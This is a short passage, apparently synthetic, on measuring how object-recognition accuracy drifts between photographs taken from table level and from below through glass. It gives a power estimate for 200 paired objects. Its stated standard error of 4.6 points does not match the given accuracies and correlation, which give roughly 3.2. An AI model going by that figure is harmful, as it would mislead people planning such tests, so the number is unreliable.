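A modest number of photographs from the extreme angle would help more than many more from moderate angles. Suppose a tester photographs 200 objects both at table level and from below through glass, and makes matching renders. With accuracies near 70% and correlations of 0.5, the drift has a standard error of 4.6 points. That is too large to rule out a 5-point drift, but a 15-point drift would be statistically significant about nine times in ten.
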